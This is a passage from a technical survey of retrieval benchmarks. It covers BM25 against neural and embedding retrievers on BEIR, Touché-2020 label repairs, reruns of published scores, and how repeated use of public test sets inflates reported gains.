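Machine labelling can introduce its own bias. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) cites an experiment in which language-model judgements favoured rerankers built on language models. Rankings can also depend on how relevance is defined. *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (2026) gave credit only for labelled passages that contain evidence for an answer, and the top system changed on four of five collections. That study removed labels and added none, so it doesn't measure the effect of missing labels.

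### Touché-2020

By 2024, more than 20 published neural models had scored below BM25 on Touché-2020. To explain why, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*, tested five existing models without retraining them. These were the dense models TAS-B, Contriever and DRAGON+, along with SPLADE v2 and CITADEL+, which keeps several vectors per document, as ColBERT does.

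BM25's top-ten results averaged more than 600 words, about as long as the documents judged relevant, while each neural model's averaged under 350. The six systems ranked in the same order by nDCG@10 as by average result length. For the query "Should social security be privatized?", DRAGON+'s top result was a document whose title restates the question as a claim and whose entire body is the word "Pass". Such entries are common on debate sites. More than half of TAS-B's top-ten results were under 20 words long and either unjudged or judged not relevant, compared with 0.8 per cent of BM25's.

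Two attempts to repair the documents had mixed results. Adding ten machine-written queries to each document helped TAS-B but did little for the others. Replacing documents with GPT-3.5 summaries helped DRAGON+ and CITADEL+ but hurt BM25, probably because the summaries dropped some of the query's words. To save money, the researchers summarised only the 2,214 documents that already had relevance judgements, so the test is weak evidence of how summaries would work across a whole collection.

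They then cleaned the collection by removing all titles and the fifth of documents whose bodies had fewer than 20 words. They chose this cutoff because it gave the best scores on the test queries. That could have favoured one system, but all six improved as the cutoff rose to 20 words. The cutoff removed 429 judged documents, 382 of which had been judged not relevant.

Finally, they hired annotators with debating experience to judge every document in the six systems' top ten results that still had no relevance label. Of the 1,064 new judgements, 78 per cent were relevant or highly relevant, compared with 4 per cent of the new documents in TREC-8. The Touché organisers had judged only the top five results from 12 rankings, most of them lexical, and had missed many relevant documents.

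| System | nDCG@10, original | Cleaned collection | Cleaned, with new judgements | Holes in the top ten, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 | 61.6% |
| CITADEL+ | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 | 60.2% |
| SPLADE v2 | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 | 66.3% |
| DRAGON+ | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 | 69.2% |
| Contriever | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 | 71.4% |
| TAS-B | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 | 77.8% |

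The original labels had lowered every system's scores, including BM25's. They had lowered the dense models' scores more, and BM25's lead over TAS-B fell from 0.205 to 0.103 after the corrections. Its lead over the best neural model, CITADEL+, grew from 0.028 to 0.067 because cleaning the collection helped BM25 much more.

To explain why BM25 still won, Thakur and colleagues tested a rule from retrieval theory called LNC2: a document pasted together with copies of itself should not score lower than the original. BM25 satisfies it by construction. If a document is repeated $m$ times, its word counts and its length both grow $m$-fold, and the fraction in the formula becomes

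$$\frac{tf}{k_1\left(\frac{1-b}{m}+b\,\frac{L_d}{L_{avg}}\right)+tf}$$

A larger $m$ shrinks the denominator and raises the score, unless $b=1$, in which case the score stays the same. In the experiment, BM25 satisfied the rule 99.6 per cent of the time, CITADEL+ 75.3 per cent and TAS-B 35.2 per cent. Repeating a text usually lowered its TAS-B score, which is odd given that good arguments tend to be long. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) cites a related finding that adding a relevant sentence to a document could lower its rank.

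This plausibly explains much of the gap, but not all of it. On pairs of real Touché documents, BM25 followed two other length rules no more often than the neural models did. It also kept its lead after the shortest documents were removed. The queries may also favor BM25, since Kamalloo and colleagues point out that documents relevant to a question like "Is obesity a disease?" are very likely to contain the query's words. A few topics could also account for the lead of 0.067, which on 49 queries equals about three queries moving from zero to a perfect score.

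### How far BM25's own scores move

Many BEIR datasets give each document a title. Thakur and colleagues indexed title and body as separate fields in 2021, so that Lucene scores each field and combines the two with equal weight. The simpler choice is to join them into one text. Kamalloo and colleagues ran both:

| Dataset | Separate fields | One field |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.753 | 0.651 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.656 | 0.595 |
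| Climate-FEVER | 0.213 | 0.165 |
| Touché-2020 | 0.367 | 0.442 |
| BioASQ | 0.465 | 0.522 |
| HotpotQA | 0.603 | 0.633 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.429 | 0.424 |

The averages are almost equal, but scores on individual datasets differ by up to 0.1. Indexing the title and body as separate fields gives title matches extra weight. This probably helps on FEVER, where the title of a Wikipedia article names its subject and the claim often does too. On Touché, the title states a position that matches the query whether or not the body argues for it. BM25 also improved sharply on Touché when researchers removed the titles in the 2024 study.

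Field choice can't explain the newer neural models' lead. Even using whichever of the two settings scored better on each test set, BM25 would average 0.439, below Contriever and SPLADE in the same experiments.

The ArguAna score has a different cause. BM25 scored 0.315 there in the BEIR paper and 0.414 in Kamalloo and colleagues, although both used separate fields and their BM25 scores on the other 17 datasets agree to within 0.001. The scores probably differ because each ArguAna query is also an argument in the collection. BM25 ranks the identical text first, but the labels mark it as irrelevant because the task is to find the counterargument. If the query is at rank 1 and the right answer is at rank 2, nDCG@10 is 0.631, and removing the query from the results raises it to 1.

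The scoring script that Kamalloo and colleagues described in 2023 drops the query itself from the search results, and *WhatWorkedBench* (2026) removes matching texts from ArguAna for every system it tests. TAS-B's score is nearly the same in the papers (0.429 and 0.427), so the 2021 evaluation had probably already dropped the query from the dense models' results but not from BM25's.

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) still lists the low BM25 figure on ArguAna, 0.315, beside 0.520 for a newer embedding model, BGE-M3. With BM25 at 0.414, BGE-M3's lead would be about half as large. Some papers don't give enough detail to check a baseline. *When Do Anchor-Based Pointwise LLM Rerankers Help?* (2026) reproduces an earlier reranking study with its own values of $k_1$ and $b$, because the original did not state them.

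### What the corrections do to the BEIR average

TAS-B is the one dense model with scores before and after each of the three main corrections: the new TREC-COVID judgements, the cleaned and relabelled Touché, and the ArguAna rescoring. Putting them into the 2021 results gives this:

| Dataset | BM25's lead over TAS-B, 2021 | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 0.175 | 0.113 |
| Touché-2020 | 0.205 | 0.103 |
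| ArguAna | −0.114 | −0.015 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.009 | 0.005 |

Missing judgements and Touché's junk documents had raised BM25's scores relative to TAS-B's, and the ArguAna scoring had lowered them. These errors nearly cancel, so correcting them barely changes the gap between the two systems. Models that return few title-only papers, such as ANCE, can gain more from the TREC-COVID labels.

Relabelling the remaining datasets could help either BM25 or the neural models. BioASQ and Signal-1M also have labels that came largely from word matching, and BM25 beat nearly every dense model on both, so complete judgements would probably narrow its lead. BM25 lost badly on Natural Questions, but the relabelling by Ban and colleagues suggests that it was closer to the neural models than the original labels showed.

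## 2023 to 2026: Embedding models built on large language models, and what reruns found

Many dense retrievers released since 2023 score well above BM25 on BEIR. In a September 2026 rerun, the best of them averaged 0.612 on 14 BEIR datasets, while BM25 averaged 0.427.

### How the newer dense models differ

These models still compare one query vector with one passage vector, as DPR does. Their developers changed the network that produces the vectors, its training data and its input text.

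The usual version of BERT has 110 million parameters, while the versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that many newer retrievers use have about 7 billion. Llama 2 and Mistral learn to predict the next word of a text, so their output at each word depends on that word and the ones before it. Only the last output depends on the whole text. RepLLaMA, a retriever built on Llama 2, therefore adds an end marker to every text and uses the output there as the embedding. LLM2Vec and Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2 instead let every output depend on the whole text. NV-Embed-v2 then passes the outputs through one more trained layer and averages them.

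Training usually has two stages. In *UIBK-Embedding*, Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt (2026) pretrained a small retriever on 331 million text pairs, then trained it further on 1.56 million labelled queries with 14 hard negatives each. Those queries came from collections such as MS MARCO, Natural Questions and FEVER, so part of its BEIR score is in-domain, as it is for many newer models. Some developers also train on synthetic data. For E5-mistral, Microsoft had GPT models invent search tasks and then write a query, a relevant passage and a hard negative for each.

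Many newer models also take an instruction before the query, such as "retrieve documents that support or refute the claim", so the same sentence gets one vector for fact checking and another for finding duplicate questions. This is a response to task shift, which Thakur and colleagues blamed in 2021 for some of the dense models' failures.

Retrievers built on Mistral 7B also produce larger embeddings, with 4,096 numbers per text compared with 768 for DPR. At four bytes per number, the embeddings for a million passages take about 16 GB instead of 3 GB.

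### SPLADE-v3

Learned sparse models improved too, without a large language model. SPLADE-v3, which the South Korean company Naver released in 2024, keeps the design of SPLADE v2 and changes the training. It adds a second distillation loss to Margin-MSE. This loss converts the teacher's scores for a query's candidate passages into shares $T_j$ that add up to 1, converts the model's own scores into shares $S_j$ in the same way, and compares them:

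$$L=\sum_j T_j\ln\frac{T_j}{S_j},\qquad S_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose the teacher scores three passages 5, 4 and 0. One model scores them 5, 2 and 0, and another scores them 5, 4 and −2. Each model is off by two points on one passage, and Margin-MSE, measured against the top passage, is 4 for both. The new loss is 0.27 for the error on the second passage and 0.006 for the error on the third, so training concentrates on passages near the top of the ranking.

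### MTEB

Researchers have mostly compared embedding models on MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, since Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues released it in October 2022. It covers eight kinds of task, including classification and clustering, and takes its English retrieval data from BEIR. The retrieval average covers 15 datasets, BEIR's 14 public ones plus MS MARCO. In *Maintaining MTEB*, Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) count more than 170 contributors, who have extended the project to over 250 languages. The public leaderboard shows how much of the benchmark each model trained on.

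*Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) lists the ten retrieval tasks in a later English version of MTEB. This version drops six of the 15 datasets, including Natural Questions and MS MARCO, keeps two of the 12 CQADupStack forums, and shrinks the large Wikipedia collections to relevant documents and hard negatives. The same model therefore has two MTEB retrieval averages. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding-4B scores 0.616 on the 15 datasets and 0.641 on the ten tasks.

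### A rerun of 33 retrievers

Most published scores come from each model's developers, who use their own code and settings. In a September 2026 study, Velev and Spitz ran 33 retrievers themselves under near-identical conditions: BM25, four learned sparse models, 25 dense or late-interaction models, and three systems that use a language model to expand the query or the documents. They ran BM25 with Anserini's defaults and put title and text in one field.

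The seven test sets were MS MARCO, two TREC Deep Learning tracks, the 14 public BEIR datasets counted as one, LoTTE, and two tests of whether retrievers follow instructions. LoTTE consists of questions on specialised topics from the Stack Exchange forums and is scored by success@5, the share of queries with at least one relevant post in the first five results.

| Retriever | Built on | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | BEIR, nDCG@10 | LoTTE, success@5 |
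|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | word counts | 0.185 | 0.427 | 0.477 |
| query2doc | BM25, with text from a language model added to the query | 0.204 | 0.462 | 0.495 |
| TAS-B | BERT | 0.340 | 0.427 | 0.572 |
| ColBERTv2 | BERT | 0.397 | 0.490 | 0.675 |
| SPLADE-v3 | BERT | 0.403 | 0.508 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | Qwen3 | 0.309 | 0.529 | 0.689 |
| GritLM | Mistral 7B | 0.356 | 0.571 | 0.853 |
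| GTE large v1.5 | BERT | 0.361 | 0.587 | 0.794 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | Mistral 7B | 0.389 | 0.612 | 0.876 |

On BEIR, 24 of the 32 other systems had a higher average score than BM25, seven had a lower one, and TAS-B tied with it. The seven lower-scoring systems all date from 2022 or earlier.

A large language model is not necessary for a high score on BEIR. GTE, a BERT-type network from Alibaba, beat GritLM, RepLLaMA (0.534) and LLM2Vec (0.523). GTE also scored 0.160 higher than TAS-B, which has the same kind of encoder, so much of the progress since 2021 probably comes from training data and methods.

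SPLADE-v3, GTE and NV-Embed-v2 each beat BM25 on 13 of the 14 BEIR datasets, all except Touché-2020. NV-Embed-v2's largest lead was on the finance questions in FiQA, where it scored 0.649 and BM25 scored 0.236. On Touché-2020, BM25 scored 0.442, higher than all 32 other systems. The closest were query2doc (0.422) and docT5query (0.409), which both use BM25 to search, and the best neural retriever was Google's EmbeddingGemma (0.369). The study used the original Touché documents and labels, which the 2024 work had found faulty.

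The gap on LoTTE is even wider, but LoTTE may not be an unfamiliar domain for the newer models. Abdallah and colleagues point out that the public collection they pretrained on includes Stack Exchange data.

The study also measured query times on machines with four H100 GPUs. Averaged over all the test sets, BM25 was fastest at 28 ms per query and RepLLaMA slowest at 229 ms. On BEIR, NV-Embed-v2 scored 0.025 higher than GTE in nDCG@10 but took 159 ms per query, compared with GTE's 37 ms. On LoTTE, GTE took 52 ms and NV-Embed-v2 took 210 ms. These times include loading the index, spread over all the queries, so they are unreliable on small tests. For example, ColBERTv2 took 79 ms per query on MS MARCO's 6,980 queries and 659 ms on the 43 queries of TREC 2019, although both tests search the same passages.

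Velev and Spitz compared the tenth of queries on which each system did worst, to see whether retrievers fail on the same ones. On MS MARCO, these sets overlapped by about half for the newer dense models, measured as shared queries divided by all queries in either set. Systems of different types overlapped less, so the researchers recommend building hybrids across types, though they did not test any.

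### Why reruns differ from published scores

For 109 of their 297 results, Velev and Spitz found a published score to compare with. They measured each difference in standard errors:

$$\Delta_\sigma=\frac{\hat{\mu}-m_{\text{pub}}}{\text{SE}}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the rerun's score and $m_{\text{pub}}$ is the published one. The standard error comes from resampling the queries 1,000 times and measuring how much the average score varies. In 33 cases the scores differed by at least two standard errors, and the rerun was lower in 27 of those. BM25 matched its published scores on MS MARCO, both TREC tracks and BEIR.

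The standard error depends on the number of queries, so the count of 33 includes both small and large differences. ColBERTv2's shortfall of 0.009 on BEIR counts as a deviation because it is 2.3 standard errors, but docT5query's shortfall of 0.040 on TREC 2019, which has 43 queries, is only 1.2 standard errors and doesn't count.

| Likely cause | Retriever and test | Rerun minus published score |
|---|---|---|
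| One general prompt for all datasets | KaLM-Embedding, BEIR | −0.090 |
| One general prompt for all datasets | NV-Embed-v2, BEIR | −0.027 |
| Passages without titles | coCondenser, MS MARCO | −0.042 |
| A different checkpoint | SPARTA, BEIR | −0.081 |
| Shorter context length | RepLLaMA, BEIR | −0.017 |
| A newer language model | HyDE, TREC 2020 | +0.137 |

Velev and Spitz did not test these causes one at a time, so they are only likely explanations. Prompts could plausibly matter because developers often write a separate instruction for each dataset, while the rerun gave each model that accepts instructions a single general one. KaLM-Embedding, a Chinese model with half a billion parameters, lost more than any other retriever.

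Two versions of MS MARCO are in circulation, and the one with document titles gives higher scores. The rerun left titles out. Titles can also lower scores, as they do on ArguAna.

The original trained weights for SPARTA and DeepCT were unavailable, so Velev and Spitz used other people's versions. DeepCT scored 0.063 below its published result on MS MARCO but 0.065 above it on BEIR. They suggest that the gain came from using the BM25 settings in DeepCT's original paper, whereas the BEIR team had used Anserini's defaults. If so, the 2021 results understated DeepCT's performance, though it still trails BM25 in the rerun (0.375 to 0.427).

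The original RepLLaMA experiments used up to 2,048 tokens of each text, and the rerun used up to 1,024 to save time. HyDE has a language model write an imaginary answer to the query, then searches for real passages that resemble it. OpenAI had withdrawn the language model HyDE originally used, and a newer open model did better.

MTEB's maintainers ran into similar problems when they replaced scores reported by developers with a central repository of results. Chung and colleagues found that some models need a fixed prefix on each text, such as "query:" or "passage:", and others need different prompts for different tasks. The BGE models scored far below their published results until MTEB could add these prefixes.

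Such choices can change the scores of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. *Axis-LoRA* (2026) reports an average of 0.545 on six BEIR datasets, against 0.588 on the official leaderboard, and attributes the gap mainly to truncating long texts. For the same six datasets, the MTEB scores listed by Abdallah and colleagues average 0.565, and those of Velev and Spitz average 0.522. BM25 averages 0.396 on these datasets in the Velev and Spitz rerun, so the model's lead over BM25 could be from 0.126 to 0.192, depending on whose run is used.

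### What an off-the-shelf test measures

Velev and Spitz set out to measure what a user gets by downloading a model and following its public instructions. This suits a company choosing a search system without labelled data for tuning. They likewise leave BM25's $k_1$ and $b$ at their defaults. The test cannot show how well a model performs at its best, and a low score may come from poor documentation. NV-Embed-v2's shortfall of 0.027 is small compared with its 0.185 lead over BM25 but larger than its lead over GTE.

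The rules for choosing retrievers also shaped the results. A retriever needed public weights, more than 100 citations and competitive scores, and the researchers usually picked one version from each family. This left out recent models that few papers had cited yet, and large versions such as Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The researchers also excluded hybrids and retrievers trained for reasoning. The study therefore probably understates how well the best dense models perform, and it doesn't test BM25 as part of a hybrid.

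### HAKARI-Bench

*HAKARI-Bench* (Tateno, June 2026) covered more recent models and many more tasks by keeping each task small. It has 551 retrieval tasks in 43 languages, taken from 35 existing benchmarks. Each task typically has 50 to 200 queries and at most about 10,000 documents. Tateno tested 55 systems, including BM25 and 33 dense models, and all the neural systems had about a billion parameters or fewer. Tateno kept each model's prompt setting fixed across tasks. BM25 used a suitable word splitter for each language, which matters for languages such as Japanese that do not put spaces between words.

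Averaged over the 35 benchmarks, BM25 scored 0.502 and ranked 24th of 38 first-stage systems. The best was jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, a dense model with 596 million parameters, at 0.649. BM25 ranked lower on the 13 English BEIR tasks, placing 36th of 44 with 0.572. The top two were late-interaction models, led by ColBERT-Zero at 0.680, and SPLADE-v3 was 13th at 0.641. BM25 ranked first on both sets of long documents, where many dense models cut off the text before the relevant part.

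BM25 scores higher on the small BEIR tasks (0.572) than on the full datasets (0.427), partly because a collection of 10,000 documents contains fewer wrong answers that look right. The small tasks preserve the ranking of systems better than they preserve the scores. For 19 models with scores on both, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.973. Tateno warns against drawing conclusions from differences of less than 0.01 in the overall average.

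HAKARI-Bench also tested shorter embeddings, using models trained to work with only the first part of each vector. The models kept about 99 per cent of their full-length score at half the length and about 95 per cent at a quarter, which makes much of the extra storage for newer embeddings optional.

### Scores in late 2026

In October 2026, Abdallah and colleagues compared their new model with 156 models that had complete BEIR results in MTEB's repository. Their model has 179 million parameters, combines dense and late-interaction scores, and averaged 0.598 across the 15 BEIR datasets. Nine models scored higher, all with at least 1.5 billion parameters, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B at 0.628. The version of Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.555, so size helps within that family.

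Without MS MARCO, Qwen3-Embedding-8B averages 0.641 on the 14 datasets that Velev and Spitz used. That is 0.214 above their BM25 score, though the two numbers come from different runs. In the original BEIR results, the best dense retriever averaged slightly less than BM25.

The best embedding models may no longer need a reranker on data like BEIR's. In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) report that a strong embedding model scored 0.631 on BEIR without a reranker, while the best pipeline with one scored 0.603. In the 2021 comparison, BM25 followed by a cross-encoder was the strongest system.

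Touché is still an exception. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.359 on the original version, below BM25's 0.442. MTEB's ten-task version uses the repaired Touché from 2024, where Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 0.738 and BM25 had scored 0.785 in the 2024 study. Assessors in that study judged all of BM25's top ten results but none of Qwen's, so some of Qwen's relevant results may be scored as irrelevant.

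## 2022 to 2026: How repeated use of a public benchmark inflates reported gains

BEIR's test queries and relevance judgements have been public since 2021, so developers can score a new retriever on them as often as they like before publishing. Most papers run BM25 with default settings, so it doesn't benefit from this repeated testing. Part of a neural model's reported lead may therefore come from benchmark overfitting, and that part would disappear on new queries of the same kind. Developers can cause this overfitting in four ways, and the evidence for each differs.

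| What developers do | Evidence in retrieval |
|---|---|
| Try many variants and publish the one with the best test score | Leaderboard organisers have seen signs of it. Its effect on BEIR scores is an inference from statistics. |
| Choose settings on the test queries, because a dataset has no others | Documented in individual papers. The total effect is an inference. |
| Train on the training data that comes with a benchmark's datasets | Documented. Developers disclose it, and MTEB's leaderboard counts it. |
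| Train on generated text that resembles the benchmark | Developers describe generating training data. Any inflation from it is an inference. |

### The best of twenty variants

Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good variants of a model, and each variant's benchmark score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the developer publishes the highest score, it will be too high by 1.87 standard deviations on average, or about 0.009. BM25's score stays the same, so the model's reported lead over BM25 also grows by about 0.009, even though the model is no better.

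The errors are not really independent, because every variant answers the same queries. If the test happens to contain unusually hard queries, all the variants score lower together, which has no effect on which one wins. Only the part of the error that differs between variants matters. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error, $\rho$ the correlation between the errors of any two variants, and $m_k$ the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, the winner's average excess is

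$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k$$

| Variants tried | Excess, independent errors | Excess, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.013 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives similarity between models as one reason test sets can survive heavy reuse. The inflation in reported gains also shrinks when the variants differ in true quality. A variant that is really 0.05 better than the others would win on almost any set of queries, so luck contributes little to its win.

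These amounts are small compared with the largest leads over BM25. NV-Embed-v2 led by 0.185 on 14 BEIR datasets in the September 2026 rerun, which is more than testing any realistic number of variants would produce. But Contriever's lead across all 18 datasets was 0.019, and many papers claim progress based on gains of 0.01 or less.

The inflation grows when later papers build on the top-scoring model. A group with a high score publishes its code, and other groups start from it because it is the best model available. A modified model answers most queries as its parent did, so it inherits much of the parent's luck on those queries. Correlated errors therefore limit the inflation in a single round but carry it over to the next. Suppose ten groups in turn take the current leader, try 20 changes that bring no real improvement, and keep the best result. If each changed model keeps all of its parent's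 luck and adds an error of its own of 0.0016 (the amount left at a correlation of 0.9), each round inflates the score by 0.003 and ten rounds inflate it by 0.03. This is a pessimistic case, since some changes do help and a changed model usually loses part of the inherited luck.

### Why small datasets matter so much

An error of 0.005 is realistic for BEIR. Suppose that the nDCG@10 of single queries varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 on every dataset. The standard error of a dataset's score is then 0.3 divided by the square root of its number of queries, which is 0.043 for the 49 queries of Touché-2020 and 0.003 for the 13,145 of CQADupStack. The error of the macro-average is

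$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{18}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{18}\frac{0.3^2}{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of test queries in dataset $i$. With the query counts that Thakur and colleagues list, this comes to 0.0049.

Touché-2020, TREC-COVID, TREC-NEWS and Signal-1M each have fewer than 100 test queries. These four datasets account for 22 per cent of the weight in the macro-average and 78 per cent of its sampling variance. BEIR has about 47,000 test queries, yet its macro-average is as noisy as a plain average over roughly 3,700. A developer who keeps whichever variant has the highest macro-average is therefore selecting largely for luck on the roughly 250 queries in those datasets.

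### Adaptive data analysis

If a researcher fixes a list of models before seeing any test scores, standard statistics can allow for the length of the list. For scores between 0 and 1, $k$ models and $n$ test queries, there is a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that no score is further from its true value than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 queries and $\delta=0.05$, this margin is 0.014 for one model, 0.023 for a thousand and 0.030 for a million. A test set that size can therefore evaluate a great many models with little error, as long as nobody designs a model in response to earlier results.

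Researchers look at a benchmark score, change the model and test again, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal study of the problem. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) showed how misleading scores can become, using an attack on a machine learning competition with yes-or-no questions. The organisers keep the answers secret but report every submission's score. The attacker submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that scored above 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each remaining list agrees with the secret answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

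With 4,000 scored questions, a surviving list gets about 50.6 per cent right on average. After 1,000 submissions, the combined vote of the roughly 500 surviving lists would score about 61 per cent. It would score 50 per cent on any other questions, because the attacker has learned nothing about the task. The inflation grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than the margin for a fixed list. Honest researchers don't work this way, but the example shows that the margin above is no longer valid once earlier scores influence later submissions.

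In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed Thresholdout, a reusable holdout that protects a hidden test set by revealing less about it. A program holds the test data and compares a model's test score with its training score. If the two are close, the program returns only the training score. If they are far apart, it returns the test score with random noise added. For example, if the threshold is 0.03 and a model scores 0.70 in training and 0.69 on the test, the researcher gets back 0.70 and learns only that the model has not overfitted. If the model scores 0.60 on the test, the researcher gets a number near 0.60. The program gives a fixed number of these noisy answers and then stops responding. The number of scores researchers can safely request can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as few requests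 reveal overfitting.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits a leaderboard. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin. With a margin of 0.01 and a best score of 0.700, a submission that scores 0.704 leaves the leaderboard at 0.700, so the team can't tell whether its change helped a little or hurt. The Ladder's worst-case error bound grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises that bound by about a quarter, whereas the inflation from the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard can rise tenfold.

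BEIR can use neither method. Both need an organiser who keeps the test labels, and anyone can download BEIR's.

### Little overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle

Evidence from other fields suggests that reuse alone usually does much less harm than it could in theory. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections that researchers had used for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could and tested existing models on the new images.

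Accuracy fell significantly on the new test, but the newest models fell least. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test images, the newest models should have fallen most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. Each percentage point gained on the old test corresponded to more than one point on the new one, and the models kept almost the same order. Recht and colleagues conclude that adaptation to the test set is an unlikely cause of the drop, and that the new images were probably slightly harder.

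Roelofs and colleagues then studied Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. Competitors see their scores on a public part of the test data during the contest, and a private part determines the final ranking. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that the study found little evidence of substantial overfitting in about a hundred competitions. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) adds that public scores predicted the private ranking remarkably well, a result that surprised its authors.

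Blum and Hardt had also found no sign of overfitting in a Kaggle contest on photo quality, which drew 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. The top 50 entries had slightly larger errors on the public data than on the private data, the reverse of what overfitting would produce. They suggest that many analysts already behave like the Ladder, checking only whether a new model clearly beats the previous best. The leading entries were also very similar and tended to fail on the same photos, so there was less chance variation between their scores to select from.

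These findings are good evidence against severe overfitting on BEIR, but they come from different conditions. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* notes that test sets in machine learning usually have at least ten thousand examples. Only two of BEIR's 18 datasets, Quora and CQADupStack, have that many queries. ImageNet also has 1,000 classes, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites theoretical work showing that a test set with many classes is harder to overfit. Neither study covers developers who train on the benchmark's own data, which retrieval researchers do openly.

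### The MS MARCO leaderboards

The best-documented case in retrieval is MS MARCO, whose organisers kept the labels for the leaderboard queries secret. *Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) compares a TREC evaluation, where everyone submits before seeing any results, with a leaderboard, where groups learn what works from each other's entries. Sharing code, normally good practice, lets groups on a leaderboard tune on the hidden queries together without meaning to. A group that reruns the leader's code with a new random seed may set a record by luck.

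They also report that some teams submitted from throwaway accounts under vague names and asked to add their real name only if the run did well. From around late 2020 the organisers required teams to identify themselves. They also limited teams to two runs in any 30 days and asked them not to submit runs that differed only in a seed or a setting. They encrypted the submitted rankings so that nobody could study them for clues. Some early teams had already submitted more often than these rules allowed.

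*Significant Improvements over the State of the Art?* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the records on the document leaderboard were real improvements. It compared the ten runs that had held first place between August 2020 and February 2021 with the first of them, on 5,793 hidden queries. MRR@100 is the same measure as MRR@10 but counts the first hundred results.

| Record | Lead over the first record, MRR@100 | p-value (t-test) |
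|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.003 | 0.72 |
| 3rd | 0.015 | 0.04 |
| 4th | 0.018 | 0.01 |
| 5th | 0.024 | 0.0008 |
| 7th | 0.033 | 0.000004 |
| 10th | 0.052 | below 0.0000000001 |

These p-values are not yet corrected for the number of comparisons. Lin and colleagues count the fifth record as the first to improve significantly on the initial one. The tenth record led the ninth by 0.011, but the difference was not significant in two of their three tests (p = 0.11 and 0.15). The tenth run was more likely to find the labelled document, but when both runs found it, the ninth ranked it higher, at an average position of 5.2 against 5.8. A new record often meant little by itself, although the runs did improve over the six months.

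A significance test can't detect overfitting, because it uses the same queries that teams may have been tuning on. The organisers therefore had every team rank 45 extra queries from TREC 2020 that did not count towards the public score. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, report that the top public run placed between third and sixth of about 40 runs on these queries, depending on the labels and the measure. They doubt that a run which led only through overfitting would have placed so high. The top run also came from an institution that had made only two submissions, while the two busiest institutions had made 12 and 11. But 45 queries are far too few to detect an inflation of 0.01, because the standard error is around 0.045.

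In 2022, Lin and colleagues looked for another sign of overfitting by comparing each run's score on the hidden queries with its score on the development queries, whose labels are public. Nearly all runs scored lower on the hidden queries. For document ranking, the gap grew moderately over time, which they say may reflect some overfitting to the development set. They report no such growth for passage ranking. Most retrieval papers report MS MARCO scores on the development queries, and the passage scores quoted earlier for ANCE and SPLADE are also development scores.

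Craswell and colleagues rank ways of testing by their risk of overfitting. A single submission on new queries is safest, a leaderboard with hidden labels is somewhat worse, and a public test collection is worst, because researchers can use it without limit or record. The MS MARCO results are mildly reassuring, but they come from a leaderboard with rules that BEIR, a public test collection, has never had.

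The blogger stephantul, in *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, makes the same complaint about MTEB. Developers can climb the leaderboard without training on any of its data, by trying many changes in private and disclosing only the ones that worked. This is an argument from how the benchmark works, with no measurement behind it. (RTEB is a newer benchmark that keeps some of its datasets private.)

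### Tuning where BEIR has no development queries

Developers normally use development queries to choose settings, such as the weight of BM25 in a hybrid, and run the test queries only once. Only six of BEIR's 18 datasets come with development queries: NFCorpus, HotpotQA, FiQA, Quora, DBPedia and FEVER. Natural Questions, BioASQ and SciFact have training data, part of which developers could set aside for this. The other nine, including Touché-2020 and TREC-COVID, have only test queries, so anyone tuning a setting for them has to use those queries or find similar data elsewhere.

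BEIR is meant to be a zero-shot test, but researchers sometimes tune on it, as they did when choosing the length cutoff in the 2024 study of Touché-2020. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls tuning on the test set common in machine learning generally. It suggests that researchers accept the practice because large models are expensive to tune, and because they assume that a comparison is fair if every model is treated the same way.

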